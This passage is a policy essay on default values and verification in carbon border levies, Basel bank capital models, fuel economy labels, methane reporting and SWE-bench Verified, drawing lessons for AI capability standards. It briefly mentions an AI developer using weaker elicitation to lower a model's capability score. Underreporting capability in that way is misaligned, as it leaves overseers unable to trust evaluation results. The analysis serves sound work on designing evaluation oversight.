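An invented country with four steel mills shows how the mark-up works. The mills emit 1.4, 1.6, 2.3 and 2.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, so the average is 2.0. Each exports the same amount, measuring is free, and importers declare either the measured figure or the default, whichever is lower.

| Mark-up | Default | Mills that measure | Declared emissions, one tonne of steel from each mill (true total 8.0) |
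|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2 | 7.0 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 3 | 7.7 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 3 | 7.9 |

Without a mark-up, the two clean mills measure their emissions, the two dirty ones use the average, and an eighth of the emissions go undeclared. A 30% mark-up recovers most of them, but the dirtiest mill still benefits from using the default. A conservative default therefore greatly reduces underreporting, but only a default at least as high as the worst case eliminates it.

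The second design idea here is to set the default high enough that most reporters gain by measuring. The UK plans to do the same in its border levy, which starts in January 2027. SteelOrbis' *UK publishes illustrative CBAM rate and default emissions values* (2026) reports that the government's guiding principle is that a default should give no advantage over measuring. The UK's mark-up is 10% for everything except fertilisers. In the example above, the two dirtier mills would still gain by using a default with a 10% mark-up.

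The EU also had to stop importers from choosing among defaults. If a factory doesn't know where a material came from, the importer must use the value for the country with the highest emissions. Otherwise a factory with a high-emission supplier could get a lower value by claiming not to know the source. Importers may combine measured and default values along a supply chain, but Eurometal's *provisional cbam calculation values pass committee vote* notes that once they use a default for a material, they can't use measured values for the earlier steps in making it.

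### Objections from exporters

Turkish cement makers say the defaults are far too high for them. Their association puts their actual emissions at 0.88 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of clinker, the main ingredient of cement, against a default of 1.551 (ABC Money, *TURKCIMENTO Warns EU Carbon Border Mechanism Could Harm Turkish Cement Exports*, 2026). Türkiye has no default of its own for clinker, so the value for "other countries" applies. The association calculates that problems verifying its data could raise the carbon cost from about €20 to €80 per tonne of clinker.

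The default is 76% higher than the actual figure, but the cost is four times as high because importers pay for only part of the emissions. EU producers still receive some free allowances, and importers get a matching deduction. If the deduction is the same in both cases, the association's figures imply that it is about 0.66 tonnes, which leaves around 0.22 tonnes to pay for with measured data and 0.9 with the default. A small mark-up can therefore raise the bill substantially, though here it is probably the smaller problem. The default of 1.551 is exactly 10% above 1.41, so it appears to include the 2026 mark-up already, and removing that would close only about a fifth of the gap between the default and the actual figure.

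The association doesn't object to measuring. Its members have used monitoring aligned with the EU's since 2015, and it wants the EU to accept their data until enough verifiers are available. Steel importers had a similar complaint. In S&P Global's *European steel sector reels from carbon border tax hit* (2026), Alexander Julius, president of the trade association Eurometal, called the default system "a mystery" and objected that the Commission had published more than 1,600 pages of factors in the last weeks before the rules took effect. The January article reported that verifiers weren't expected to be accredited until July.

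Small producers face a further problem, because much of the cost of verification is fixed. Suppose a site visit and audit cost €40,000 a year. In 2026, measuring would lower the charged emissions of the cleanest of the four invented mills by 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, saving €64 at a price of €80. The mill would have to export 625 tonnes a year to cover the audit. If it exported only 300 tonnes, the audit would cost more than it saved, and the mill would do better to accept the default and its mark-up, even though its emissions were well below average.

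Some of the defaults were also wrong. SteelOrbis' *Gerber Steel warns EU of serious errors in CBAM default values* (2026) reported a German distributor's complaint that Taiwan's values for stainless steel were missing, incorrect or apparently copied from other countries. Some implied that half-finished steel caused more emissions than the finished product. The Commission corrected Taiwan's values in July. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1740* (2026) reproduces the Commission's explanation that staff made transcription mistakes while assembling the tables quickly. Staff had also left out some values for seven other countries, including Albania and Zambia, so importers had to use the "other countries" values, which were at least as high as the missing ones. The corrections apply retroactively.

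The Commission wants to revise the defaults in 2026 if it can, and has promised a broader review of the defaults and mark-ups by December 2027. Eurometal's *EU Commission looks to update methodology for CBAM default values* describes the Commission's proposal for handling unreliable values. The Commission would first try to improve them, then turn to data that importers had reported during the levy's trial period. If neither worked, it would use the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions. This protects the levy, but a clean producer can pay more because its government or competitors keep poor records.

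A high default is fair only if reporters can realistically avoid it, and electricity exporters in the western Balkans mostly couldn't. According to Mondaq's *Brussels Rewrites The Rules On CBAM Electricity*, their defaults reflected only fossil-fuel power stations, even in countries with a lot of renewable energy, and the conditions for declaring actual emissions were so strict that few exporters could meet them. The Commission proposed calculating the defaults from all sources of electricity and dropping some of the conditions, including proof of an uncongested grid along the whole route. SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension* reports a provisional deal between the EU Council and Parliament that would simplify the method for electricity.

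The same deal would strengthen measures against two ways of gaming the levy, which Mondaq's *EU’s CBAM Downstream Extension And Anti-Circumvention Amendments* (2026) describes. A company can reroute its supply chain to qualify for another country's lower default. A producer with several factories can also send the output of its cleanest one to the EU and sell the rest elsewhere. In the second case, the declared emissions may be accurate, and more precise measurement wouldn't help because the producer has chosen which factory's emissions to measure.

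## Bank capital: a standard formula, banks' own models, and a floor

Banks also gain by reporting low risk, and regulators let many of the largest ones estimate the risk of their own loans. A bank has to fund part of its lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors or taxpayers. Riskier loans require more capital. Shareholders usually expect a higher return than depositors do, so a bank that reports less risk can fund its loans more cheaply.

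The common rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators from major economies. Its 1988 agreement, Basel I, gave each type of loan a risk weight from a short table. Banks multiplied each loan by its weight, added up the results to get their risk-weighted assets, and held capital of at least 8% of the total. Company loans had a weight of 100%, so a €1 million loan needed €80,000 of capital whether the borrower was a stable utility or a struggling restaurant chain. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes the main complaint about this table. Within a category, riskier loans paid more interest but needed no more capital, so banks had an incentive to choose them.

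### Why banks could choose, and what supervisors approved

Basel II, which the Committee agreed in 2004, kept a standard table and added two higher tiers. Under the foundation internal ratings-based approach, a bank estimates each company's probability of default and takes the other inputs from the regulator. Under the advanced approach, it also estimates how much of the loan it would lose in a default, how much the borrower would owe by then, and the loan's maturity. The Committee wanted to make capital follow risk more closely and encourage banks to measure risk better.

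German banks could choose whether to switch from the table to their own models. Models were expensive to build, so regulators encouraged the switch by setting the formula for banks with models to require slightly less capital on average than the table did. For one set of German loans, Behn and colleagues calculate an average risk weight of 61.6% under the table and 59.0% under the formula, which made the table a mildly conservative default. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in their data applied to use models, but those 45 held about half the loans.

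To switch to its own numbers, a bank gave the supervisor a plan that divided its loans into portfolios, usually by business unit, and set a timetable of at most five years for moving them. Before each move, the supervisor examined the models, which the bank had to have used internally for at least three years. The bank had to show that they distinguished safe borrowers from risky ones and gave reasonably accurate estimates. After a portfolio moved, the bank couldn't return it to the table or remove individual loans from it. The bank also had to validate its models every year and adjust them if their estimates didn't match actual defaults.

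Once a bank started using its own models, it eventually had to use them for every portfolio, with a few exceptions such as loans to governments. This prevented the simple kind of gaming that the US mileage rules allow. But it also left supervisors with a lot to check, because many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters in total. German supervisors examined the models roughly in the order applications arrived.

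### One mortgage through the formula

For a mortgage, the internal ratings-based formula is:

capital = loan × LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)) − PD]

risk weight = 12.5 × capital ÷ loan

PD is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year, and LGD, or loss given default, is the share of the loan the bank would then lose. R is a correlation that represents how much borrowers' fortunes depend on the same economy, and the Committee fixes it at 0.15 for mortgages. N gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given number, and G is its inverse. The 12.5 is 1 divided by 8%.

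The formula estimates the share of borrowers who would default in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. It then subtracts the average default rate, because banks should cover ordinary losses from their income and provisions, and multiplies the result by the share of each defaulted loan that the bank would lose.

For example, a €200,000 mortgage might have a PD of 1% and an LGD of 20%. G(0.01) is −2.326 and √0.15 × G(0.999) is 1.197, so their sum is about −1.13. Dividing by √0.85, or 0.922, gives −1.225, and N(−1.225) is 11.0%. The table compares this with the result if the bank estimates a PD of 0.5% instead.

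| | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate in the extreme year | 11.0% | 6.7% |
| After subtracting the average rate | 10.0% | 6.2% |
| Multiplied by an LGD of 20% | 2.0% | 1.25% |
| Capital for a €200,000 loan | €4,000 | €2,500 |
| Risk weight | 25% | 16% |

Halving the estimated PD saves the bank about €1,500 of capital on this loan. Halving the estimated LGD would save more, because capital is proportional to LGD.

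A supervisor would find it hard to show that the lower PD was wrong. Defaults cluster in recessions, so most years are better than average and a few are much worse. Under the formula's assumptions, a large group of mortgages with a true average default rate of 1% would default at a rate of 0.5% or less in about 45% of years. A bank that reported 0.5% could easily have a few years of data that seemed to support it.

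### How 32 banks rated the same borrowers

The Basel Committee's *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book* (2013) tested how much banks' estimates differed for identical borrowers. The Committee gave 32 large banking groups from 13 jurisdictions a list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Each group reported its estimated probability of default for the borrowers to which it had exposure, and its estimated loss given default if it used the advanced approach. These were therefore estimates the banks used in practice, and differences between them mostly reflected the practices of the banks and their supervisors.

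The banks generally agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were. Their estimates of loss given default (LGD) varied especially widely. For many government borrowers, the middle half of the LGD estimates spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. A bank that assumed a loss of 50% would need twice as much capital as one that assumed 25%. Some banks also seemed to assign lower probabilities of default to borrowers from their own region.

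To see how much this mattered, the Committee assumed every bank had capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets. It then replaced each bank's risk weights for governments, banks and companies with weights based on the group median. This capital ratio would fall to 7.8% for the bank with the lowest estimates and rise to 11.8% for the one with the highest. It would stay within one percentage point of 10% for 22 of the 32 banks.

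The spread is substantial, but it isn't good evidence that banks were cheating. Of the ten banks that moved by more than a point, only two had unusually low risk weights, and the other eight were more cautious than the median. Large companies and governments rarely default, so banks had little data on them. Some outliers had filled the gap with expert judgement or data on smaller companies.

The Committee also defended the variation more broadly. Banks' average risk weights for credit ranged from 11% to 62%, but banks hold very different loans, and a bank that mostly issues mortgages should have a lower average than one that lends to small businesses. In data on more than 100 banks, the Committee attributed up to three quarters of the variation to real differences in risk. That estimate is fairly rough, because the mix of broad loan types alone explained only about half of the variation by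 one measure, and the Committee's split of the differences within each type was tentative. It also argued that some diversity in method is healthy, because banks that all measure risk the same way may all react the same way in a crisis.

The comparison couldn't show whether the median was right. If all 32 banks had halved their estimates, they would have agreed just as closely. The Committee considered publishing benchmark estimates, but worried that banks would treat them as safe harbours and that capital would fall overall. A cautious bank, for instance, might lower its estimates to match the benchmark.

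### The same German companies, with and without capital at stake

Behn and colleagues compared banks' estimates with actual defaults, using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Because banks moved to their own models one portfolio at a time, the same bank had some loans under its models and others still under the standard table. The bank reported a probability of default for both groups, but this estimate affected its capital requirement only for loans under the models.

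A company that borrowed from two banks could have one loan of each kind. Both banks were estimating the company's chance of defaulting within a year, so their PDs should have been similar. But for the same company in the same year, PDs were 22–29% lower when they affected the bank's capital. At the median PD, this reduced required capital by about 12.5–17.5%. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for differences between banks.

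Actual defaults suggest that the lower estimates were wrong. Companies with loans under the models had an average PD of 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of them defaulted each year. PDs for the other loans roughly matched or slightly exceeded actual default rates, so the recession can't easily explain the difference. Banks also charged more interest on the loans under the models, 8.8% on average compared with 7.9%, which suggests that they knew these loans were at least as risky. But the interest figures come from a much smaller sample, and Behn and colleagues inferred them from repayments and company accounts.

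The underestimation was largest for the loans that looked safest. When the researchers divided the loans under the models into four equal groups by PD, the safest group had an average PD of 0.06% but an actual default rate of 0.53%. Honest mistakes would produce part of this pattern, because a group of unusually low estimates will include many that are low by accident. But honest mistakes should also make estimates too high in the riskiest group, where defaults were still about 1.2 times the estimates. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised required capital for the part of the loans without collateral by €34.7 billion, or 76%, across all four groups.

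Banks with less capital to spare gave lower PDs to the same company in the same year than banks with more, which suggests that incentives affected their estimates. An AI developer that has to add costly safeguards above a capability threshold would have a similar incentive to use weaker elicitation, since that would lower its score.

The approval process missed this. The approved models were slightly better than the unapproved ones at predicting which borrowers would default, but their PD estimates were too low overall. A bank can rank its borrowers well and still hold too little capital, because the formula depends on the level of each PD.

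Banks also didn't cut their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved; the problem was concentrated in new loans. Two years after the reform, banks were underestimating PDs for loans made in its first year by about 0.8 percentage points more than for loans made the year before. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks had less reason to record unfavourable judgement-based information, such as doubts about a company's managers. A supervisor could therefore approve a sound model and still get biased results if the bank later left out bad news. Annual validation should have caught some of this, but a single year's defaults are a noisy test.

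Behn and colleagues favor the explanation that banks used their discretion to reduce their capital requirements, though they don't accuse the banks of fraud. The underestimation was worse under the advanced approach, which gives banks more discretion. The reform also helped large banks at the expense of small ones, as banks that adopted models increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that didn't.

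### Floors on the inputs and the total

The Basel Committee agreed on its main fixes in December 2017, in the final part of Basel III. It removed internal models for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, lawsuits and failed systems. The biggest of these losses are so rare that a single bank has little data on them. Banks now use a standard formula based on the size of their business and, unless their country opts out, their past losses.

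For loans, the Committee kept internal models but limited them. Banks must now use fixed LGD values for large companies and other banks instead of their own estimates. This change targets a large source of disagreement, but the Committee largely kept the rules for lending to governments, where estimates had differed most. It also set minimum values, called input floors, for the estimates banks still make. For most loans, the PD can't be below 0.05%. That floor would have done little to correct the PDs for the safest German loans, which averaged 0.06% when they should have been nearly nine times as high.

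The output floor limits the total benefit from models:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of the bank's own result and 72.5% of the standard result

The floor appeals to bank supervisors because it works without anyone having to identify which models are biased. An AI standard could use a similar rule to stop a developer from reporting a much lower capability than the default procedure found.

Suppose the €200,000 mortgage covers 60–80% of the home's value. Its risk weight in Basel III's standard table is 30%. The floor is 72.5% of that, or 21.75%, which means capital of about €3,500. If the true PD is 1% but the bank reports 0.5%, the floor raises the required capital from €2,500 to about €3,500, still less than the €4,000 the loan needs.

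But if 0.5% is correct, the bank must hold about 40% more capital than the formula requires for that risk. And if the bank makes only mortgages of this kind, the floor sets the same capital requirement for any average PD below about 0.8%, so the bank can't reduce its capital by choosing safer borrowers. That partly brings back the problem with Basel I. The bank has a reason to make riskier loans within the same category, because they pay more interest and need no extra capital until the floor stops binding.

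The floor applies to a bank's total, so its effect on a mortgage depends on what else the bank holds. The table shows two invented banks with €100 billion of loans each. Company loans have a weight of 100% under the standard formula and 90% in the banks' models.

| Loans | Own models (€bn) | Standard table (€bn) | 72.5% of standard (€bn) | Risk-weighted assets (€bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages only | 15.6 | 30.0 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
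| Half mortgages, half company loans | 52.8 | 65.0 | 47.1 | 52.8 |

The floor raises the mortgage bank's capital requirement but not the mixed bank's, even though the two banks make identical mortgages and estimate their risk the same way. The Basel Committee found a similar pattern in 2013 with older floors tied to Basel I. Those floors constrained 16 banks, raising their risk-weighted assets by almost nothing to nearly 80%. Banks with more household lending tended to have larger increases.

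A bank above the floor can also underestimate its risk. The mixed bank could lower its own result by another 11% before reaching the floor. In the German data, loans assessed with banks' own models had an average risk weight of 49.0%, about 80% of the average for loans under the standard table. These were different loans, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a floor of 72.5% would have left much of the underestimation that Behn and colleagues found uncorrected. A higher floor would correct more of it but would also penalise more banks whose loans really are safe.

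### The EU, the UK and the US in late 2026

The EU has applied most of the final rules since January 2025 but has postponed those on trading risk. It is phasing in the output floor, which is 55% in 2026 and reaches 72.5% in 2030. Banks also get temporary relief for some low-risk mortgages and for companies without a credit rating, where the standard table's figures may be much too high.

The UK's rules take effect in January 2027, and its floor also reaches 72.5% in 2030. Banks there expect the rules to affect them differently. Mok (2026), in *UK banks face divergent Basel 3.1 capital outcomes*, reported that Lloyds expected to benefit in two ways, while an increase in Barclays' risk-weighted assets could offset some of its relief elsewhere.

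Rules on internal models for trading risk will follow in January 2028. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA sets out adjustments to its market risk internal model approach* proposes to monitor the results of a test of these models for three years, instead of one year, before those results can affect capital requirements. It would also change the calculation for banks that use models for only some of their trading, because their requirements could otherwise rise as they gradually moved to the higher tier.

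The US is likely to abandon internal models for loans. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration*, the largest US banks now calculate their capital requirements using both the standard approach and their own models, and must meet the higher of the two. In effect, they already have an output floor of 100%, so they pay to build and maintain models that can raise their requirements but can't lower them below the standard result.

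In March, the three federal banking agencies proposed replacing the two calculations with a single, more detailed standard approach (Orrick, 2026). The charge for operational risk would depend on a bank's volume of business (OCC, *Bulletin 2026-9*, 2026). Banks could still use models for trading risk, with a standard method as a fallback. The agencies rejected Basel's output floor for those models (Mondaq, *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*). The Federal Reserve hasn't yet adopted the final version. Schroeder (*Bowman*, 2026) reported on December 1 that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, expected a vote by the end of the year.

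Dropping the models won't necessarily make banks hold more capital, because that depends on the weights in the new table. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reports that the March proposal would reduce large banks' requirements by about 5%, whereas a 2023 draft would have raised them by up to 20%. Banks lobbied hard against the earlier draft and still want changes to this one, including to its treatment of unused credit lines they can cancel at any time, such as the unspent part of a credit card limit. Banks currently need no capital for these lines, but the proposal would count 10% of them as if customers had borrowed the money. Banks warn that they might have to offer less credit, while regulators doubt that banks would cancel the lines in a crisis.

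## Fuel economy labels and methane reports: checking the default against a measurement

Bank regulators use the standard formula to limit what a bank can gain from its own models, not to check whether the formula suits that bank. Under US fuel economy rules, a car maker must check a default figure against a measurement before putting it on a label. Oil and gas companies in a UN methane programme go further and check their whole list of emission sources against a separate measurement.

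### Two tests with an adjustment, or all five

The label on a new US car gives its miles per gallon (mpg) in the city and on the highway. Car makers run the tests themselves, and the US environmental regulator, the EPA, confirms about 15% of the results. There are five laboratory tests:

1. City driving, with heating and air conditioning off
2. Highway driving, with heating and air conditioning off
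3. Faster and more aggressive driving, with heating and air conditioning off
4. Driving at 95°F (35°C) with the air conditioning on
5. Driving at 20°F (−7°C) with the heater and defroster on

The vehicle-specific method combines the results of all five. The derived method uses only the first two and applies an average adjustment for everything else:

derived mpg = 1 ÷ (intercept + slope ÷ test mpg)

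According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the EPA sets the intercept and slope using past cars' results on all five tests. City and highway driving each have their own intercept and slope.

The equation is easier to follow in gallons per mile. Suppose the city slope is 1.16 and the intercept is 0.004 (invented figures). A car that gets 30 mpg on the city test burns 0.0333 gallons per mile. The slope raises this by 16% and the intercept adds 0.004, which makes 0.0427 gallons per mile, or 23.4 mpg. With an invented highway slope of 1.3 and intercept of 0.003, a car that gets 42 mpg on the highway test has a derived figure of 29.5 mpg.

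The derived figure should be about right for a car similar to those the EPA used to set the equation. It will be too high for a car that loses more efficiency than usual in the cold or under hard acceleration.

### When a car fails the comparison

eCFR's *Criteria for determining the fuel economy label calculation method* sets out the trigger. The maker applies it each model year to every test group, a set of cars that it certifies together for emissions. Using the group's official emissions tests, it calculates both the five-test city figure and the derived one. If the five-test figure is at least 96% of the derived figure, the maker may use the derived method for the city figures of all the models in the group. If it is lower, the maker must use the five-test method for both city and highway.

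A group that passes on city driving then goes through the same comparison for highway driving, with a limit of 95%. If it fails on highway driving, the maker can keep the derived city figure and use a modified five-test formula for the highway figure.

The three invented cars below all got 30 and 42 mpg on the first two tests, so they have the same derived figures of 23.4 and 29.5 mpg. To keep those figures, a car needs five-test results of at least 22.5 and 28.0 mpg.

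| | Five-test city | Five-test highway | Method for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 22.8 | 28.6 | Derived for both |
| Car B | 21.9 | 28.6 | Five-test for both |
| Car C | 22.8 | 27.4 | Derived for city, modified five-test for highway |

Car B might be a hybrid whose engine has to run in cold weather to heat the cabin. Its city figure drops from 23.4 to 21.9. Car A's city figure stays slightly too high, so driving it 12,000 miles in the city will burn about 14 gallons more than the label implies.

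This check takes little extra work because it reuses tests from emissions certification. A group that passes can skip the three extra tests that, according to the eCFR, labelling generally involves. The check also avoids the main weakness of the IPCC's test for key categories, because the maker has a measurement before anyone decides whether the default is good enough.

The check is one-sided, though, because the derived method is optional. A maker can report the vehicle-specific figure if the car does better on all five tests, or the derived figure if it does slightly worse. Makers can therefore choose the more favorable method, as drivers can under the US mileage rules, but the tolerance limits the overstatement to about 4% for the city and 5% for the highway. The test results for one vehicle also decide the method for a whole group, which may include models that would have failed.

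Makers of battery electric cars may skip the comparison and multiply the results of the first two tests by 0.7. A car that scores the equivalent of 130 mpg then gets a figure of 91, however much cold weather reduces its efficiency.

The trigger was still in force in July 2026. EPA (2006) introduced it for 2011 and later models, and the agency last amended it in April 2024. According to the eCFR, the agency changed another section of the same regulations in February 2026 but did not change the tolerances.

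### Five levels of methane reporting

The Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0 (OGMP 2.0) is a voluntary programme that the UN Environment Programme launched in 2020 with the European Commission and a group of companies. Members report methane separately for each asset, which might be one offshore platform or all the wells in a region. Training slides from OGMP 2.0 (2025) describe five levels of reporting.

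| Level | What the company estimates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole asset | Gas produced × average national emissions per unit of gas |
| 2 | Broad categories, such as venting and flaring | The Level 1 estimate × a standard share for venting |
| 3 | Each type of source | Hours a compressor runs × standard emissions per hour for that type |
| 4 | Each type of source, using the company's own data | Hours a compressor runs × a factor measured on a sample of the company's compressors |
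| 5 | The whole asset, by two routes | The Level 4 total reconciled with a measurement of the site |

The first three levels use standard emission factors, applied in increasing detail. Level 4 requires information about the actual equipment. OGMP 2.0's *Use of Site-level Technology and Acceptable L4 Methods* (2026) allows detailed engineering calculations and simulations as well as direct measurements. Companies don't have to complete the levels in order, and they can measure a site at any stage, but they need a Level 4 inventory before reaching Level 5.

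OGMP 2.0 (2026) gives companies three years to reach its "Gold Standard" for assets they operate and five for those they part-own. Companies only need to aim for Level 5 at the assets that make up 95% of their emissions. As under the IPCC's test, an asset could escape measurement if its first estimate is far too low.

### Sources missing from the list

Measurements from the air suggest that inventories can be very incomplete. *US oil and gas system emissions*, a Stanford-led study, combined nearly one million aerial site measurements from 15 campaigns in six US regions, which account for 52% of the country's onshore oil production and 29% of its gas production. Its estimate of methane emissions was about three times the official government estimate, which relies heavily on standard factors. Part of the study's total comes from simulations rather than direct measurement.

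Measurements at individual wells help explain how such gaps arise. Finnegan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Methane Emissions from Oil Fields in the Central Valley of CA*, studied 172 wells in two fields near Bakersfield, California. Oil wells also bring up gas, which operators either collect or vent through an open pipe. Wells with an open pipe emitted an average of 1.26 kg of methane an hour, about 100 times as much as wells with a collection system.

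The researchers also surveyed 440 of the 2,064 wells in the two fields, partly by drone, and 43% of those had no collection system. Multiplying these figures suggests that the two fields emit very roughly 10,000 tonnes of methane a year. Yet reports for the whole basin listed only 61 tons of vented casinghead gas.

A more accurate emission factor wouldn't have closed this gap, because the source was almost absent from the reports. A Level 1 default would also have been misleading, because it assigns more methane to wells that produce more, even though 97% of the most productive wells had a collection system, compared with 36% of the least productive.

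The fuel economy check couldn't catch this kind of error. It identifies a car that departs from the average, but it compares the derived figure only with results from the same five tests. If those tests leave out something that matters, such as towing a trailer, a car can pass and still have a misleading label. A whole-site measurement can detect methane from sources nobody thought to list, although it may not show which equipment is responsible.

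I think an AI standard would need both kinds of check. A regulator could compare the default procedure with a fuller test on one model from each family, and require fuller testing of the whole family if the scores differed by more than a set tolerance. That would catch a model that the default harness suits badly, but it would miss a dangerous ability that none of the benchmark's questions cover. To find such an ability, experts might have to attempt complete tasks with the finished product. Even then, nobody can measure a model's total capability the way an aircraft can measure a site's methane emissions.

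### An afternoon's measurement and a year's emissions

Companies can measure a whole site with sensors on a drone, plane, truck or sometimes a satellite. OGMP 2.0's *Reconciliation and Uncertainty (U&R) in methane emissions estimates for OGMP2.0* (2025) explains how to compare the result with the Level 4 inventory. The company calculates an uncertainty range for each, such as a 95% interval, and ideally the two ranges agree. If they don't, the company investigates and adjusts its total up or down.

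The table shows an invented gas plant. The uncertainty of the total assumes that the errors in the four sources are independent.

| | Methane (kg an hour) |
|---|---|
| Compressors | 30 ± 6 |
| Flare | 12 ± 5 |
| Storage tanks | 8 ± 3 |
| Small leaks | 5 ± 2 |
| Level 4 total | 55 ± 9 |
| Drone measurement of the site | 90 ± 20 |

The inventory estimate is 46 to 64 kg an hour and the drone measurement is 70 to 110, so the company has to look for a reason for the difference. Its engineers find a tank hatch stuck open that releases about 30 kg an hour. Adding this brings the inventory estimate to 85 kg, well within the range measured by the drone.

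The company still doesn't know its emissions for the year. Without the hatch, 55 kg an hour comes to 482 tonnes. The total is about 548 tonnes if the hatch was open for three months and 745 if it was open all year. Multiplying the drone's reading by the number of hours in a year would give 788 tonnes. To choose between these figures, the company needs maintenance records or earlier surveys, and a more precise drone wouldn't help. When Finnegan and colleagues repeated their measurements at a well during the same visit, the results typically varied by only about 5%, but that is little evidence of what the well emits in another month.

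A snapshot can also miss large emissions. Suppose the plant empties a pipeline for maintenance ten times a year, releasing five tonnes of methane over an hour each time. These releases add 50 tonnes to the annual total, but a measurement in a randomly chosen hour has only about a 0.1% chance of catching one. If it did, scaling that hour up to a year would give around 44,000 tonnes.

OGMP 2.0 asks companies to compare figures for the same sources and the same period, and suggests two ways to do this. A company with detailed records can use its inventory to estimate emissions during the hour of the measurement, given what the equipment was doing, and compare that estimate with the reading. Otherwise, it can measure the site often enough to estimate a yearly average.

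A company with many similar sites can instead measure a sample of them once. This assumes that measuring many sites at about the same time shows a similar spread of emissions to measuring one site repeatedly. The assumption could fail if, for example, all the sites emit more in winter and the company measures them in summer.

Sampling also works badly when a few sites cause most of the emissions. In the Californian fields, the top 5.7% of wells emitted at least half of the methane. Suppose a company has 100 sites, of which five emit 10 kg an hour and the rest emit 0.5 kg, for a total of 97.5 kg an hour. If it measures ten sites at random, there is a 58% chance that it misses all five large emitters. It would then measure 0.5 kg an hour at all ten sites and estimate a total of 50 kg an hour, about half the true figure.

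The two estimates also need to be independent. The older guidance called for companies to use different methods or technologies for the inventory and the site measurement. The clarification that OGMP 2.0 approved in February 2026 lets them use the same technology for both under certain conditions, one of which is that the two datasets are independent. This probably makes Level 5 cheaper, but it weakens the check. If a type of sensor reads 20% low, two separate surveys with it could agree closely and both be wrong.

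A company can also claim Level 5 before the two figures agree if it has investigated the discrepancy and learned enough to derive a new estimate. It can then plan to correct the Level 4 inventory the following year. UNEP's staff review companies' measurement plans and data, so someone outside the company at least sees the reasoning.

### How many companies have reached the top

By October 2026 the partnership had 163 members, which produced 43% of the world's oil and gas, and OGMP 2.0 classed 69% of their reported emissions as measurement-based. ABC Color's *Más de 160 empresas comunican un 69 % de emisiones de metano* (2026) reports that 90 of the members (55%) had Gold Standard status. These companies account for 33% of world production, but some are still working towards Level 5 under an approved plan. Production at the highest level rose from 7% of the world total in 2024 to 16%, a little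 over a third of what members produce.

Moving up a reporting level can make a company look worse. EDF, an environmental group, found that reported methane per unit of production falls as members move from Level 2 to Level 4, then rises at Level 5 as they discover new sources. Members' total reported emissions also rose from 2 million tonnes in 2024 to 2.5 million in 2025. S&P Global linked the increase to emissions that companies had previously missed or measured poorly, though some of it may have come from new members.

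Unlike the EU's import levy, the partnership doesn't add a mark-up to its defaults, so a company that fears measurements would show high emissions can stay at a low reporting level or not join. The members that have reached Level 5 may therefore have unusually low emissions. In 2024 their Level 5 assets emitted methane equal to about 0.1% of the energy they produced. According to OGMP 2.0, that is one-tenth to one-twentieth of the estimated industry average.

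Measuring can benefit companies by showing them where to cut emissions. The Queenslander's *Gas industry urged to pull ’emergency brake’ on warming* (2026) describes how the Australian producer Woodside traced 70% of one facility's methane to three turbines. Changing the guidance on the minimum load for those turbines could save 700 tonnes a year.

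## SWE-bench Verified: one benchmark, many ways of running it

From 2024 into 2026, the leading AI companies announced new models with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark of 500 software repair tasks, but they had no common procedure for running it. Each company chose its own tools, settings and number of trials, and some left out tasks.

Each task comes from a problem that someone reported on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model gets the report and the code as it was before programmers fixed the problem, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

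The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many unfair tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of its tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious flaw, which removed 68%. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from the rest. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set and 16% of the old one, partly because the new set has a larger share of easy tasks.

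### What each company ran

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026. The person who wrote its announcement also wrote an essay comparing how three companies had run it. The table combines the essay's findings with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, an outside evaluator's account of its own runs. Dashes mark details missing from these sources.

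| Model | Tasks | Tools | Reasoning | Trials averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Command line, file editor, planning tool | – | – |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 500 | Command line, file editor | Off | – |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | Apparently the same | Apparently off | 5 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | – | On | 25 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 500 | – | Maximum effort | 5 |
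| OpenAI, o3-mini and later | 477 | – | – | 4 |
| Google, Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | Command line, file operations, submit button | – | 10 |

According to the essay, only two of the scores in Anthropic's table of results for Claude Opus 4.6 were comparable with each other. The essay attributes some of the changes in how benchmarks are run to the rush before a launch. For instance, if technical faults spoil three of ten planned trials, a company may just report five.

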